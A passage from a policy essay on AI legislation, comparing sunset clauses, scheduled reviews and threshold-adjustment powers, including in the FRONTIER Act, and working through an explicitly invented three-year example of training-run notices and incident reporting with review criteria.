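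A statute can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying the parts that will not become outdated, such as who decides, how sure they must be and when an order expires. The agency can then publish test methods and update them as models change. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this, but it does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. The Secretary must apply any published methods before making the finding needed for a final order, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid that constraint could leave them unpublished.

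### How a rule changes, or fails to

Review devices differ most in what happens if nobody acts:

| Device | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Limits on state laws in the June 2026 draft, for three years | The rule ends |
| Agency review on a schedule | FRONTIER Act thresholds, every two years | The thresholds stay |
| Advice to the legislature on a schedule | A 2024 bill in Congress, every two years | The definition stays |
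| Power to change a threshold | EU, in either direction; FRONTIER Act, upwards only | The threshold stays |

A sunset clause makes a rule's supporters justify it again. Saxena reports that the June draft would have let Congress renew the limits on state laws after three years. But a useful rule can expire by accident. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites to tell the government when they held more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme lapsed three days after the House vote.

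American agencies already work under a limited sunset rule. The White House budget office can approve a form for at most three years, and BIS noted in its proposal that nobody has to answer a form without a valid approval number.

Scheduled reviews put the rule at less risk but are easier to ignore. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never passed, would have had Commerce send Congress, every two years, any changes it recommended to the definition of a covered model. Congress would then have had to pass another law to adopt them.

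The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds, but not lower them, without a new law, according to both its text and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the dangerous developers and leaves out the harmless ones, taking account of more efficient training methods, but could not do so if that level were below the current threshold. A mistaken increase might also be permanent, unless a court accepted that repealing the regulation restored the original threshold.

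The schedule is also slow. A change could take effect only 180 days or more after publication, so two and a half years could pass between one review and the next change, even if officials finished each review on time. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler describe, the largest runs would grow about 32-fold in that period. The Under Secretary should be able to raise or lower the threshold within limits that Congress sets, without waiting for the two-year review.

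### A three-year duty, worked through

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires developers to give notice of planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to report serious incidents involving models of any size. Both duties end on 30 June 2030 unless they meet a test written into the law.

The test depends on how many reports were useful. A report counts as useful if officials took a recorded step because of it, such as ordering a test or warning another company, and could not have learned the same thing from public sources. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checks each claim that a report was useful, because the office that receives the reports has an interest in exaggerating their value.

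| Decision | Criterion fixed at the outset |
|---|---|
| Widen | If two models below the threshold cause serious incidents in one year, officials must start designating small models that match the abilities of covered ones |
| Narrow | If more than half of a year's notices concern models weaker than the best openly published one, officials must raise the threshold enough to exempt at least half of those models |
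| End | Notices of runs lapse unless at least three were useful in three years; incident reports lapse unless at least three were |

The invented results are:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of runs | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| Notices about models weaker than the best published one | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| Useful notices | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incident reports | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Incidents caused by models below the threshold | 0 | 2 | 1 |
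| Useful incident reports | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Officials leave the rule unchanged after the first year. In the second year, 20 of 36 notices concern models that are already behind published ones, so officials raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26, which would have exempted 12 of the 20. Two small distilled models also cause incidents that year, so officials start designating small models with unusual abilities. The duty now covers fewer large runs and more small models because the size of a run has become a poorer guide to danger, overstating it for some large runs and understating it for some small ones.

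In June 2030, the incident reports pass the review easily because 12 of them were useful. Only two notices of training runs were useful, so the duty to file them lapses.

Ending the duty because it produced fewer than three useful notices may be a mistake. If one notice in 20 is useful in the long run, 80 notices should produce about four useful ones, but there is a 23% chance of two or fewer. Lowering the pass mark from three to two would cut the risk of ending such a duty to about 9%. It would also raise the chance of keeping a nearly worthless duty, in which one notice in 100 is useful, from 5% to 19%. The legislature has to choose between these errors before it sees any results. Since a notice costs little, the lower mark would be reasonable.

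The count also leaves out companies that improved their security because they knew officials would ask about it. Auditors could compare companies' security before and after the duty began, though they could rarely prove that the duty caused any improvement. Congress could still renew the notice requirement by an ordinary vote, using three years of filings as evidence.
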